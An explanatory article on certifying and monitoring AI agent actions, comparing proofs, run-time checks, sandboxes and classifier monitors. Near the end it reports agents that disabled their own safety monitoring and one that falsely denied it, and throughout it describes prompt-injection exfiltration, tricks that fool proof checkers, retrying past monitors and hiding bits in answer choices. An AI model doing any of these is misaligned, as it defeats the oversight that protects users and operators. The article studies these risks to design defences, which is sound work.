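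Prices and bookings can change while the agent works on a proof. Between calls, the Airlock therefore runs a control routine that waits, corrects a problem or ends the contract. The agent chooses how many rounds of this routine its proof allows for. The proof must cover every state those rounds could lead to, and it expires after that many rounds.

The agent runs in a sandbox and can affect the outside world only through the contract's tools. C therefore holds even if the agent is hostile, as long as the checker is sound, the models cover everything that can happen, the control routine follows the contract, and the sandbox has no gaps.

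### What proofs permit that fixed rules forbid

A simple rule could enforce the 2,000-euro travel budget by capping each of the three nights at 600 euros, which would keep the total to at most 1,800. But Ciliberto and colleagues point out that this rule would reject a first night at 900 euros followed by two at 500, even though the total of 1,900 is within budget. An agent that can prove its bookings stay within 2,000 euros may make all three.

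A better rule would track the running total, but someone would have to think of it and show that it was safe. The researchers prove that no safe rule based on the same models and records can admit a call whose statement is false. If someone has proved a rule safe, the agent can turn that proof into a certificate for any call the rule admits, so requiring proofs is at least as permissive as any such rule for the same contract. For some contracts, no program can decide which statements are true. Any safe rule that always reaches an answer must then refuse some call whose statement is true, but an agent can still make that call if it finds a proof.

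Proofs can also make new deals possible, because the two sides don't have to trust each other. The travel agency can collect its 300-euro fee only after proving that it has booked the three nights and obtained the visa, and the family can't withhold the fee after that.

### Safe calls that still fail

The following case is a variation on the travel contract, not an example from the paper. Suppose a hotel may add up to 100 euros in fees to the price of a booking. The agent has spent 900 of the 2,000 euros and wants to book a room for 1,050. With the highest fee, the total would be

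900 + 1,050 + 100 = 2,050 euros,

so the statement is false and the Airlock refuses the booking. The hotel would actually have charged a fee of 20 euros, for a total of 1,970.

The agent can book a room for up to 1,000 euros instead. If no suitable room costs that little, the family loses its trip because of a fee that the hotel would never have charged. The original booking would pass if another tool could first obtain a binding quote for the fee, because the agent could then prove that the total is 1,970 euros.

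The original contract avoids this problem by using payment instructions with a spending limit, such as single-use virtual cards. The limit includes fees, and the payment company must enforce it. But the Airlock's ledger never lowers an entry, because a hotel may send a late charge. If the agent reserves 900 euros and the hotel charges 850, the agent can't spend the other 50 euros for the rest of the contract.

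The agent may also be unable to prove that it has finished its task. Suppose the agency's fee depends on the hotel still holding the room, and in the model the hotel can cancel at any time. A confirmation proves only that the hotel once accepted the booking. The agency can't collect its fee, even if the hotel is still holding the room, unless the hotel commits to holding it until a stated date.

In all these cases, the model allows a bad outcome that doesn't happen. In others, the statement is true but the agent runs out of time before finding a proof. A checker can also reject a correct answer because its certificate is incomplete or contains an invalid entry. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) describes a checker that accepts 2² = 4 only along with the earlier steps of the calculation, such as 2¹ = 2. It also rejects a complete calculation if an unused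 entry is out of range. An agent can easily repair such small certificates, but a missing step in a long proof may be hard to find.

The sandbox also keeps the agent from using any website or service that nobody has written a model for. The contract has no tool for it, so the agent can't request it, and the loss doesn't show up as a refusal.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove their guarantees but leave evaluation to later work, so they don't measure how much their approach reduces task success. They propose measuring whether contracts capture the intended task, whether agents find proofs in time, and whether they complete useful work at an acceptable total cost. They also want rejected calls reported alongside task success, so that a system can't score well by rejecting everything.

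### Guaranteed safe AI

The travel contract needs a world model that covers only bookings, payments and a passport. Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending the idea to advanced AI in general, which they call *guaranteed safe AI*. Their proposal needs a much broader world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that shows the AI system meets the specification according to the model.

They argue that testing alone can't give strong guarantees. OpenAI's ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. A self-driving car that has covered a million miles safely may become less safe if other drivers learn to behave more aggressively around it. Bridges became much safer once engineers understood the theory behind them. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and the rate later fell below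 0.4% per decade.

The bridge comparison supports using models, but it doesn't necessarily support demanding proofs. Engineers also rely on safety margins, inspections and materials whose strength they have measured many times. An AI system that deals with people has little to rely on that is as well measured as the strength of a steel beam.

The definition of guaranteed safe AI allows weaker guarantees than a proof. A verifier may give a reliable upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that becomes correct as computing time grows indefinitely. But at any finite time the estimate may be too low, so a verifier that relies on it isn't sound.

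### ARIA's gatekeeper

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency backed a program called Safeguarded AI with £59 million to develop this approach (ARIA, 2025). *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the original plan for a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system operate only within agreed limits. Advanced AI models would help experts write the world model and the specification, search for proofs, and train a controller that is easy to verify. People would audit the world model, and a verified program would check the proofs.

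The program aimed to show that AI could improve both the performance and the robustness of existing operations in at least one narrow domain. Full use of AI in that domain had to be worth billions of pounds. Candidate domains included balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains, planning clinical trials and allocating mobile-phone channels.

Meeting that aim would show that certified AI can be useful, but not how much performance is lost by requiring certification. A certified controller could beat today's grid operators and still do far worse than an equally safe controller without a certificate. One of the program's technical goals came closer to the right comparison by calling for a simulated controller with proven safety limits to outperform uncertified ones.

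Dalrymple also built a simple model of whether competing AI developers would agree to use superhuman AI only with quantitative guarantees until the worst risks had passed. It relies on rough assumptions about the value at stake. In the model, people initially expect AI with these guarantees to deliver 3% of the profit of unconstrained AI during that period. A successful program raises their estimate to 6%, but the true figure is 20%. These numbers are illustrative, but even the highest implies losing 80% of the profit to the combined costs of safety and certification.

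ARIA had planned to award £18 million to a non-profit organization for the program's machine-learning work, scheduled for 2026 and 2027, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that it had stopped the selection because the latest AI models were improving so quickly that it expected many of the planned capabilities to arrive soon without a dedicated team.

ARIA first moved its effort to the tools for writing models and checking proofs. In 2026 it announced a further shift towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics. Software and chips are easier subjects than clinical trials because designers already have exact descriptions of what each program or chip should do. The agency was still turning its tools into usable infrastructure then, so it had not yet demonstrated better performance and robustness.

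### Which kinds of work have a usable model

How much useful behavior a proof requirement blocks depends on whether anyone can write a model and a specification for the work.

| Work | What the model must cover | What a specification could require |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | Amounts, fees and recipients | Spending within a budget, approved recipients only |
| Scheduling | People, rooms, hours and delays | No double bookings, enough rest between shifts |
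| Power grids | Known physics, with limits on demand, weather and equipment failures | Frequency and line loads within fixed limits |
| Medicine | How a particular patient's body will respond | Dose limits are easy to state; "more good than harm" is not |
| Persuasion | How a particular person will react to a message | No agreed line separates informing from manipulating |
| New research | Results that nobody knows yet | Limits on known hazards, but not on unknown ones |

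Predicting many people together can be easier than predicting one. A grid operator can put good bounds on the total demand of a million households because their individual habits largely average out. An agent trying to persuade one customer can't rely on this averaging.

Most fields have some requirements that can be proved and others that can't. A hospital could certify that a pump never exceeds a maximum dose, although nobody could prove that the drug will help the patient. A laboratory could certify that a robot never heats a sample above 80 degrees, but it could not certify that an unfamiliar mixture is harmless at 70.

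Proof-Carrying Contracts can handle some judgments that nobody can write as a formula. The parties appoint an "expert", such as a language model with a fixed prompt, and treat its verdict as the truth. The agent can then prove that the expert gave a hotel at least 7 out of 10. This lets certificates cover much more work, but the proof doesn't show that the hotel is good. Ciliberto and colleagues warn that a hotel could write its description to win a high rating.

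### How caution removes useful actions

When nobody knows exactly how the world will respond, a model can stay sound by allowing more outcomes. But the proof must cover every added outcome, so a single unsafe one makes the action impossible to certify. Shields in reinforcement learning become too strict for the same reason.

Ciliberto and colleagues show how this works with an agent that runs cloud-computing jobs on a budget. The jobs keep costing money while they shut down, so the contract must always leave enough to stop them. If b is the bill so far, r the fastest rate at which it can grow, h the longest time a shutdown can take and B the budget, the contract requires

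b + r·h ≤ B.

Suppose the budget is $1,000 and the jobs cost up to $2 a minute. If the cloud company guarantees a shutdown within 10 minutes, the agent can let the jobs run until the bill reaches $980 before ordering a shutdown. If the company guarantees only 5 hours, the agent must order the shutdown at $400. If it guarantees only 9 hours, the agent would need to reserve $1,080, which is more than the budget, so it can't start any jobs. This is true even if every shutdown so far has taken one minute.

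The specification "this treatment never causes a death" also can't be proved if the model allows even a tiny chance of a fatal reaction, so the system withholds the treatment. But withholding it may be more dangerous than giving it. A fallback controller can keep a robot safe by stopping it, but a patient with an untreated infection is still in danger.

### Limiting the probability of harm

A limit on the probability of harm allows such actions, but someone has to choose the limit and estimate the probability. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues studied how to make that estimate in "Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?" (2024). Their method considers several hypotheses about how the world works and weighs each by how well it fits the evidence. Because nobody knows which hypothesis is true, it looks for one that is plausible but pessimistic, and uses the risk under that hypothesis to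 decide whether to block an action.

Suppose an AI system that runs a power grid wants to send extra current through an old cable. Three hypotheses fit the cable's history:

| Condition of the cable | Probability, given the evidence | Chance of a fire if the action runs |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 90% | 0.1% |
| Worn | 9.9% | 2% |
| Cracked | 0.1% | 50% |

The average risk is about 0.34%. The highest risk is 2% among hypotheses with a probability of at least 1%, and 50% among all three hypotheses. If the permitted risk is 1%, a checker that uses the average allows the action, but one that uses the worst plausible hypothesis blocks it. Raising the permitted risk to 3% makes the second checker allow it too. Allowing more actions means accepting more danger, because the fire risk is still 50% if the cable is cracked.

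More evidence can reduce refusals without raising the permitted risk. If an inspection shows that the cable is sound, all three methods put the risk at 0.1% and the action can go ahead. However, these calculations leave out any cause that nobody listed. If a faulty switch could also start a fire, the true risk may be far above the calculated limit.

### The dispute over formal verification

Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that anyone can write good enough models. Andrew Dickson's essay "Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety" (2024) argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. He thinks researchers will at best obtain guarantees about rough approximations over short periods. Predicting whether a new virus will make someone ill might require simulating an entire body at the level of molecules, starting from measurements that nobody can make. He therefore doesn't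 expect provably safe DNA-synthesis machines.

Supporters reply that a model has to be correct, but not exact. A model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. Proving that a virus can't infect people would only require showing that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell, without simulating the rest of the body.

This is a good answer to the claim that guarantees require perfect knowledge, but it means the method will reject some safe actions. The test for viruses would also reject some gene therapies, because they have to enter human cells to work. Supporters have a simpler proposal for DNA-synthesis machines, in which a biosafety board lists the permitted sequences and the machine proves only that it makes nothing else. That seems much more achievable, but it blocks every harmless sequence that the board hasn't reviewed.

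Dickson also argues that a person who receives a proof about a robot can't know whether it describes the robot in front of them without inspecting that robot. Supporters suggest addressing this with cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware. In Proof-Carrying Contracts, the parties check remotely which software the Airlock is running and record who is responsible for each remaining assumption. If a payment company breaks its promise to enforce spending limits, the family knows whom to hold responsible, but the money may already be gone.

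Other critics say that supporters cite powerful general AI to show why guarantees matter, but cite narrow engineering problems to show that guarantees are possible. Supporters accept that their approach doesn't suit chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. They hope to cover much of the economy with many narrow systems. Critics have asked what share of valuable work those systems could do. A good estimate would largely settle how much usefulness the approach gives up.

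How much useful behavior is lost also depends on how much freedom the AI system has. Some supporters worry that a powerful AI could hide messages in correct answers. They would require it to prove that its answer is the *only* correct one, so it could only give that answer or decline. An AI travel agent would struggle to book hotels under that rule, since many hotels may satisfy the contract. Letting it choose among eight acceptable hotels would make it more useful, but it could then hide three bits of information in each choice.

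### Cheaper proofs and missing models

AI now appears to be useful for finding proofs, although Dickson expected it to arrive too late to help much with formal verification. GPT-6 Astra's result on sums of two numbers passed a computer check in September 2026, and Cai and colleagues used AI tools to develop the long proofs behind their checker for the Linux kernel. Ciliberto and colleagues expect Lean's existing automation to handle routine statements about tool calls and AI provers to handle harder ones.

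Agents should refuse fewer actions if proofs take less computation. They will find more of the proofs that exist, and the world will have less time to change before each proof is finished, so the proof will have fewer outcomes to cover. Suppose an agent has 1,000 euros left and a room's price can rise by 1 euro a minute. If the agent needs an hour to complete its proof, it can request only rooms that now cost 940 euros or less, but if it needs one minute, it can request rooms that cost up to 999.

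But better provers can't make the 1,050-euro booking provably safe. The statement the agent needs to prove is false in the model, because 2,050 is more than 2,000. The model lacks a fact about the hotel's fees, which someone has to get from the hotel or learn from experience.

AI systems can help write models as well as proofs, as Dalrymple planned. They can also look for mistakes in specifications. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match. Before the family signs such a contract, an AI assistant could show them a useless trip that satisfies it. But Lean can check only whether a conclusion follows from a model, not whether the model describes the real hotel or patient. If an AI system writes a model that leaves out a danger, other AI systems can quickly produce valid certificates for dangerous actions.

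Stronger provers may also become better at exploiting how a checker receives its statements. In one Lean submission system, AI agents changed the notation so that a statement that looked difficult meant something trivial, then gave a valid proof of the trivial version. The Airlock is meant to prevent this by building each statement itself from definitions the agent can't change.

The effort needed to write models will fall fastest where many people can use the same one. A payment company's spending limits work the same way for every customer, so one carefully reviewed model can serve thousands of contracts. Modeling the effects of a new drug will still require researchers to give it to patients and wait to see how they respond.

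## Adding run-time checks and monitoring to certificates

A *hybrid design* runs certified actions freely, but it checks the others as they run, repairs them, or sends them to a monitor or a person. Similarly, a spending limit on a payment card works without predicting a hotel's fees because the payment company checks each charge as it arrives. Pérez-Acle's list must admit the required programs and exclude the forbidden ones, and a hybrid design gives the safe programs in between another chance to run. How much of the guarantee remains depends on what replaces the proof.

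### Checks made while the program runs

Jia and colleagues built Rex so that developers would no longer have to rewrite safe Linux extensions to satisfy the eBPF verifier. A Rex program may use only the safe part of Rust, a programming language whose compiler rules out most memory errors. The kernel doesn't analyze the program again when someone loads it. Rex checks what the compiler can't establish while the program runs:

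- **Memory.** Each access to a block of data whose size is not known in advance includes a test that the access stays inside the block.
- **Stack space.** The stack is the limited memory that holds a program's unfinished function calls. The compiler adds up the space a simple program needs. If a program calls itself or chooses functions as it runs, the compiler inserts a test before each call, and the program stops once it has used half of its stack. The other half is reserved for kernel functions and for cleaning up.
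- **Time.** A timer on each processor core regularly compares the program's start time with the current time and stops a program that has run too long.

When a test fails, Rex releases the locks and other kernel resources that the program holds, then returns control to the kernel.

A run-time check is easier than a proof because it only has to cover the case that occurs. In the program with the 800-byte buffer, the eBPF verifier must prove that the second write fits for every possible length of the first. If a run-time check is made after the first write has used 350 bytes, it only has to test whether the second fits in the remaining 450.

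The program is still guaranteed not to crash or hang the kernel, but it may now fail in the middle of its work. The eBPF verifier rejects a faulty program before it starts, whereas the same program might run under Rex for weeks before it fails a run-time check. Rex then removes the program from the kernel, so if it was filtering hostile traffic, that traffic is no longer filtered. Rex also removes every extension that shares the program's data tables, because the data may be inconsistent.

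Jia and colleagues used Rex to rewrite BMC, the cache that its developers had to split into seven eBPF programs. The Rex version took 326 lines of code instead of 513. On eight processor cores it handled 1.98 million requests a second, compared with 1.92 million for the eBPF version and 365,000 for Memcached without a cache in the kernel. Jia and colleagues attribute the small gain partly to no longer passing data between seven programs, which saved more time than the extra checks took. Some individual operations became slower. For example, taking and releasing a lock took 183 nanoseconds instead of 130, because Rex has to record the lock in case the program fails. The large test covered only one application, so other programs might lose some speed.

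Rex also requires trusting more code. It relies on the Rust compiler, which is larger than the eBPF verifier, and on a library of 3,500 lines, 360 of which use unsafe Rust. It also adds 2,200 lines of C to the kernel. A bug in any of these could let a bad memory access through. Jia and colleagues accept this because Rex, like eBPF, isn't meant to contain attackers.

The timer has to wait while a program is inside a kernel helper function, and it can't stop programs that run in response to certain hardware interrupts. But Rex leaves out the looping helper that let an eBPF program hold up the kernel for 800 seconds. Rex programs contain their own loops instead, which the timer can interrupt.

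A run-time check can replace a proof only if it can detect a violation just before it happens and stopping at that point is safe. A check for access beyond the end of a buffer meets both conditions. Stopping the controller of a car at 100 km/h isn't safe, which is why Simplex needs a fallback controller. A check may also not detect that an email leaks a secret in ordinary-looking words before the email is sent.

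### Refusals that come with a remedy

An agent that learns only that its call was refused has to guess what would be allowed. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a label-based checker that returns a list of ways to proceed.

APPA's labels record who may see the data in an agent's context and how far the data can be trusted. Suppose Ann, Bob and an outside client may all see the context, and the agent then reads a payroll file that only Ann and Bob may see. From then on, it may not email the client. Reading more can only shorten the list of permitted readers, so the agent can't read its way out of the problem. Depending on the rule it has run into, the agent may be able to:

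1. complete a required step first, such as logging a legal clearance
2. get approval for this exact call, valid once, from a person or a program with authority to give it
3. pass the data through a trusted program that removes the sensitive parts
4. do the risky reading in a separate branch.

A branch starts with a copy of the agent's context and labels. It might read a public web page of fault reports and return only a ticket number and a severity chosen from a fixed list. The main agent never sees the page, so it can still update an internal database, which the labels would forbid if it had read the page itself.

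The fixed list limits what an attacker can send through the branch, but a planted instruction can still make the branch report a severe fault as minor. Treating the answer as trusted is a form of endorsement, and whoever sets the policy has to decide whether to allow it. Discarding a branch also doesn't undo its external effects, such as an email it has already sent.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested the remedies on 20 simulated office tasks, with 200 attempts for each version of an agent built on the model GPT-5.6 Luna:

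| Version | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive rules | 90.5% | 33.0% |
| Full APPA | 88.0% | 0% |
| APPA without branching | 56.5% | 0% |
| APPA without remedy plans | 35.0% | 0% |

Blocking alone stopped the attacks, but without remedy plans the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks. With all the remedies, it came within 2.5 percentage points of the permissive version. The researchers ran the full system earlier than the two reduced versions, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled. They also designed the tasks to need these remedies, so the figures show how much a remedy can matter when a task needs one but don't measure how often ordinary tasks need one.

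APPA did less well on AgentThreatBench, a set of 24 tasks that other people wrote. Under ordinary instructions, the same model completed 83.3% of attempts with no defense and 69.2% with APPA, while successful attacks fell from 14.2% to none. Part of the gap in completion comes from scoring, since some correct answers lacked the exact phrase the benchmark requires.

### When restoring a call gives up a guarantee

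A remedy can also restore useful behavior by dropping one of the checks that blocked it. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies two checks to each tool call. A path check looks for any recorded route by which untrusted or secret data could influence a consequential effect, and an authority check tests whether the user's own request covers that effect. The certified version requires the final call to pass both, but in the version the researchers tested, a call blocked by the path check can still run if the authority check approves it.

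An agent with no defense completed 76.8% of a sample of AgentDojo tasks. The path check alone cut this to 13.6%, and adding the authority check raised it to 65.2%. Attacks succeeded 37.4% of the time without a defense and never with either check.

Li and colleagues point out that the restored calls no longer carry the guarantee that untrusted data can't reach the effect. Restoring them caused no measured loss of safety on this test. But results were about as good with the authority check alone, with 64.6% of tasks completed and no successful attacks, so the test can't show whether the path guarantee was useful. In a separate trial, an automated attacker that adapted to the defense succeeded on none of 30 targets, compared with 21 of 30 when the agent had no defense. With so few targets, the true success rate against the defense could still be as high as 11%.

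### Trusted substitutes

Instead of repairing a refused action, a system can let a trusted program choose another one. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents*, do this for problems such as scheduling power plants. A trusted solver can find a safe action at every step of these problems, but it is slow. Their method saves time by using an untrusted AI system's plan wherever the plan passes:

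1. The AI system proposes the next several actions.
2. A checker simulates them and stops at the first one that would break a constraint.
3. A cost test decides how many of the remaining actions to take.
4. If none pass, the solver supplies one safe action, and the process starts again.

The cost test is needed because a safe plan can still be wasteful. It accepts a group of actions if

cost of the actions + estimated cost afterwards ≤ (1 + τ) × estimated cost now,

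where τ is the permitted waste. Suppose the estimated cost now is 100 and τ is 4%. Three actions that cost 30 and leave an estimated 73 to pay pass the test, since 103 is below 104. If a fourth action brings the cost to 42 and leaves 65, the total is 107, so the system takes only three.

Safety depends only on the checker and the solver. One language model, Gemma-4-12B, broke a battery's operating limits in 98% of runs when it acted directly and in none under this scheme. When a program deliberately proposed violations, the solver had to take over at every step. The scheme then saved no time, but it still prevented every violation.

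In 50 simulated runs of a power-plant scheduling problem, plans from the model Qwen3-8B made the system 2.96 times as fast, on average, as calling the solver at every step, but the schedules cost 2.1% more. The speedup varied a lot between runs, and total computing time fell only by about half. Zhou and colleagues' method thus shortens certification without weakening the safety guarantee, as long as the solver can always provide a safe action. An agent paying an unfamiliar account has no such solver, and its only safe substitute may be to do nothing.

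Doing nothing isn't always safe either. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues trained a small language model to predict danger and choose a way out of it. In a simulated car, they compared it with a guardrail that simply stopped the driving agent when it detected danger. The guardrail that stopped the agent had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended at each refusal, whereas a real car would have kept moving. The car also reached its goal no more often with that guardrail than with none.

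The learned recovery helped, but it came with no guarantee, since a substitute preserves the guarantee only if someone has verified it. When it drove the whole way, it reached the goal in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%, while a version that could observe the car's exact position failed in 13.2%. It was also overconfident, detecting only 56% of the actions from which it would fail to recover.

### Sandboxes and actions that can be undone

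A sandbox limits what an agent's actions can reach, which removes the need to judge every one. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the sandbox in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The operating system lets the agent's commands change files only in the current project folder. The commands can reach the internet only through a program outside the sandbox, which checks each destination and asks the user about new ones.

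Both limits are necessary. Without the network limit, a hijacked agent could send out any password it can read, and without the file limit, it could alter system files and escape the sandbox. Within these limits, the agent can run most commands without asking for permission. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%.

The guarantee applies to the boundary rather than to each action. The specification is now "change nothing outside this folder and send nothing to an unapproved address", so an agent could delete the whole project inside the folder and still comply. The owner has to be able to restore the folder's contents or be willing to lose them.

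Version control stores earlier versions of each file, so programmers can restore much of their work. Claude Code's automatic mode therefore lets the agent edit files in the project without further checks. But someone has to notice a change before they can undo it, and version control can't restore work that nobody has saved to it. When a command would discard such work, the automatic check first looks at which changes are still unsaved, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

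A sandbox can also work as specified and still fail to protect the user's data because the specification is wrong. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has to contact Anthropic's servers, so their address was on its allowlist. Outside researchers showed that instructions in a malicious file could get Claude to upload the user's other files to those servers with an attacker's access key. The sandbox allowed the upload because the address was approved, and the files ended up in the attacker's account. Anthropic now rejects any request from the sandbox that uses a key other than the one it issued for that session.

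Tighter limits reduce what the agent can do. On Anthropic's website, Claude runs code in a container that disappears after the session and can't reach the user's own files. It can do little damage there, but it also can't maintain a large project on the user's computer.

### Sending uncertified actions to a monitor

Some useful actions have no certificate and cannot be remedied or undone. A designer can block all of them or let a monitor decide which to allow, but the monitor will allow some harmful actions and block some safe ones.

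Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 990 are safe, and certificates cover 70% of the safe ones. Certificate-only acceptance then runs 693 actions and refuses 297 safe ones along with the 10 unsafe ones. Now add a monitor that passes 95% of safe actions and stops 80% of unsafe ones:

| Design | Safe actions that run | Unsafe actions that run |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates only | 693 | 0 |
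| Certificates, with a monitor for the rest | 975 | 2 |
| Monitor only | 940 | 2 |
| No checks | 990 | 10 |

The monitor recovers 282 of the 297 safe actions and lets 2 unsafe ones run. If a safe action is worth v and an unsafe one costs c, adding the monitor pays when 282v is more than 2c, so an unsafe action must cost less than about 141 safe ones are worth. In general, the condition is

c/v < (p × N)/(q × M),

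where N is the number of safe actions without a certificate, M the number of unsafe actions, p the share of safe actions that the monitor passes and q the share of unsafe ones that it misses.

The threshold depends heavily on how often the agent proposes something unsafe. If 100 of the 1,000 actions were unsafe, perhaps because someone was attacking the agent, the same monitor would recover about 257 safe actions and let 20 unsafe ones run, so the threshold would fall from 141 to about 13.

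When a monitor can approve actions that lack certificates, certificates cut the number of actions it must check from 1,000 to 307 and prevent false alarms on 35 safe actions, but they don't reduce the number of unsafe actions that run. A sound checker never certifies an unsafe action, so all 10 unsafe actions reach the monitor with or without certificates. Because the monitor has fewer actions to check, the designer can use a slower and more careful one.

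### Error rates in coding agents

Programming agents provide the best published figures for this kind of monitoring. Claude Code originally asked the user before most commands, and users approved about 93% of the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the replacement, which is a hybrid design with an allowlist and a sandbox-like rule where certificates would be:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, run at once.
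2. Edits inside the project folder also run at once.
3. A language model, the classifier, judges everything else.

The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that is biased towards blocking. If it would block the action, it evaluates the same information again using step-by-step reasoning. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the system escalates to the user.

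Anthropic later compared the classifier with people. It paid 1,053 professional testers to do programming work in a test environment and, once per session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The table gives the error rates from this study and from Anthropic's other tests.

| Who or what checked | Dangerous actions in the test | Missed | False alarms on 10,000 real actions |
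|---|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Both stages | The same 52 cases | 17% | 0.4% |
| Both stages | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% | 0.4% |
| Automatic mode | 1,053 commands shown to testers | 11% | Not measured |
| Human testers | The same 1,053 commands | 86.4% | Not measured |

The 17% figure is the most relevant to an agent that is trying to help, but it comes from so few cases that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, which wasn't permission to overwrite its history.

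In the example with 1,000 actions, the quick decision alone would, on average, recover about 272 of the 297 safe actions and let 0.7 unsafe ones run. Both stages together would recover 296 and let 1.7 run. The extra reasoning recovers 24 more safe actions but lets one more unsafe one run, which is worthwhile only if an unsafe action does less harm than about 23 safe ones do good. The real tradeoff may be worse, because certificates would cover the easy actions and leave the hard ones to the classifier.

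At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent that sent 200 safe actions to the classifier would have a 55% chance of at least one wrong refusal if errors were independent. Letting the agent try something else keeps most of these refusals from ending the task. Anthropic also reports that business users of automatic mode submit about 25% more code changes, although people who chose the mode may have been more productive anyway.

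OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has a similar mode. Trajectory Labs, a testing company hired by Anthropic, made 720 attempts to hijack each of several agents through planted instructions. Against Codex with the model GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.0% of attempts succeeded when the agent had full access and 5.8% when automatic review was on. No attempt succeeded against the Claude models in automatic mode, but on average only 0.09% succeeded without that mode, so this test shows little about how much protection Claude Code's classifier adds.

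### When the calculation fails

The threshold of 141 safe actions rests on the assumption that later gains can make up for harm. That is reasonable when an agent breaks a test file, but not when it destroys a company's only copy of its customer database. Suppose one missed action in 1,000 causes an irreversible loss like that. A company whose agents propose a million actions a year would have 2,000 misses and could expect two such losses.

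A designer can keep the strict rule for actions where a mistake would do serious damage and use the monitor for the rest. For example, Claude Code's classifier is set never to approve sending secrets outside, even at the user's request, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The strict rule will again reject some safe actions, but only in these high-stakes cases.

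The calculation is also wrong if errors tend to occur together. Two monitors that each miss 20% of unsafe actions would let 4% past both if their errors were independent, but 20% if they missed the same actions. In the study with testers, people stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands and automatic mode stopped 937. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, six more than automatic mode alone.

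An agent can also get past a monitor by trying repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of getting past, an agent allowed three attempts would succeed 49% of the time. Limiting how often an agent can retry after a refusal therefore matters as much as the monitor's accuracy on a single action.

Checks that compare an agent's actions with the user's request fail when the request itself contains the attack. During an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with instructions to read the employee's cloud password file and send it to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have helped.

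People can become a weak check because they see too many prompts. By August 2026, Anthropic had reported that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its product does better than they did. But real users also avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off, and 43% of people who use the agent from a command line have approved a whole script interpreter, which lets nearly any command through.

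Sending a monitor's refusals to such a person can let through most of the unsafe actions it stopped. In the example, the monitor stops 8 unsafe actions and 15 safe ones. If a person reviews all 23 and catches unsafe ones at the testers' average rate of 13.6%, about 7 of the 8 will run. The review recovers at most 15 safe actions, so it is worthwhile only if the harm from one unsafe action is less than the benefit of about two safe ones. People may review more carefully when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. When Claude Code presents plans for whole tasks, users reject 39% of them.

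All these calculations also assume that the agent does not tamper with the monitor. In October 2026, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that OpenAI had described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

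If an agent in the example switched the monitor off, all 10 unsafe actions and all 297 uncertified safe ones would run, and the threshold would drop from 141 to about 30. The drop would be hard to notice because a disabled monitor raises no alarms. Certified actions would be as safe as before, as long as the agent couldn't also alter the checker.

Claude Code's classifier has rules against disabling logs and changing the agent's own permissions, but it can miss these actions, just as it can miss others. A boundary that the agent cannot change is more reliable. Claude Cowork runs the agent's code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and enforces two of its six main limits from outside that machine. Those two would hold even if the agent took full control of the virtual machine.
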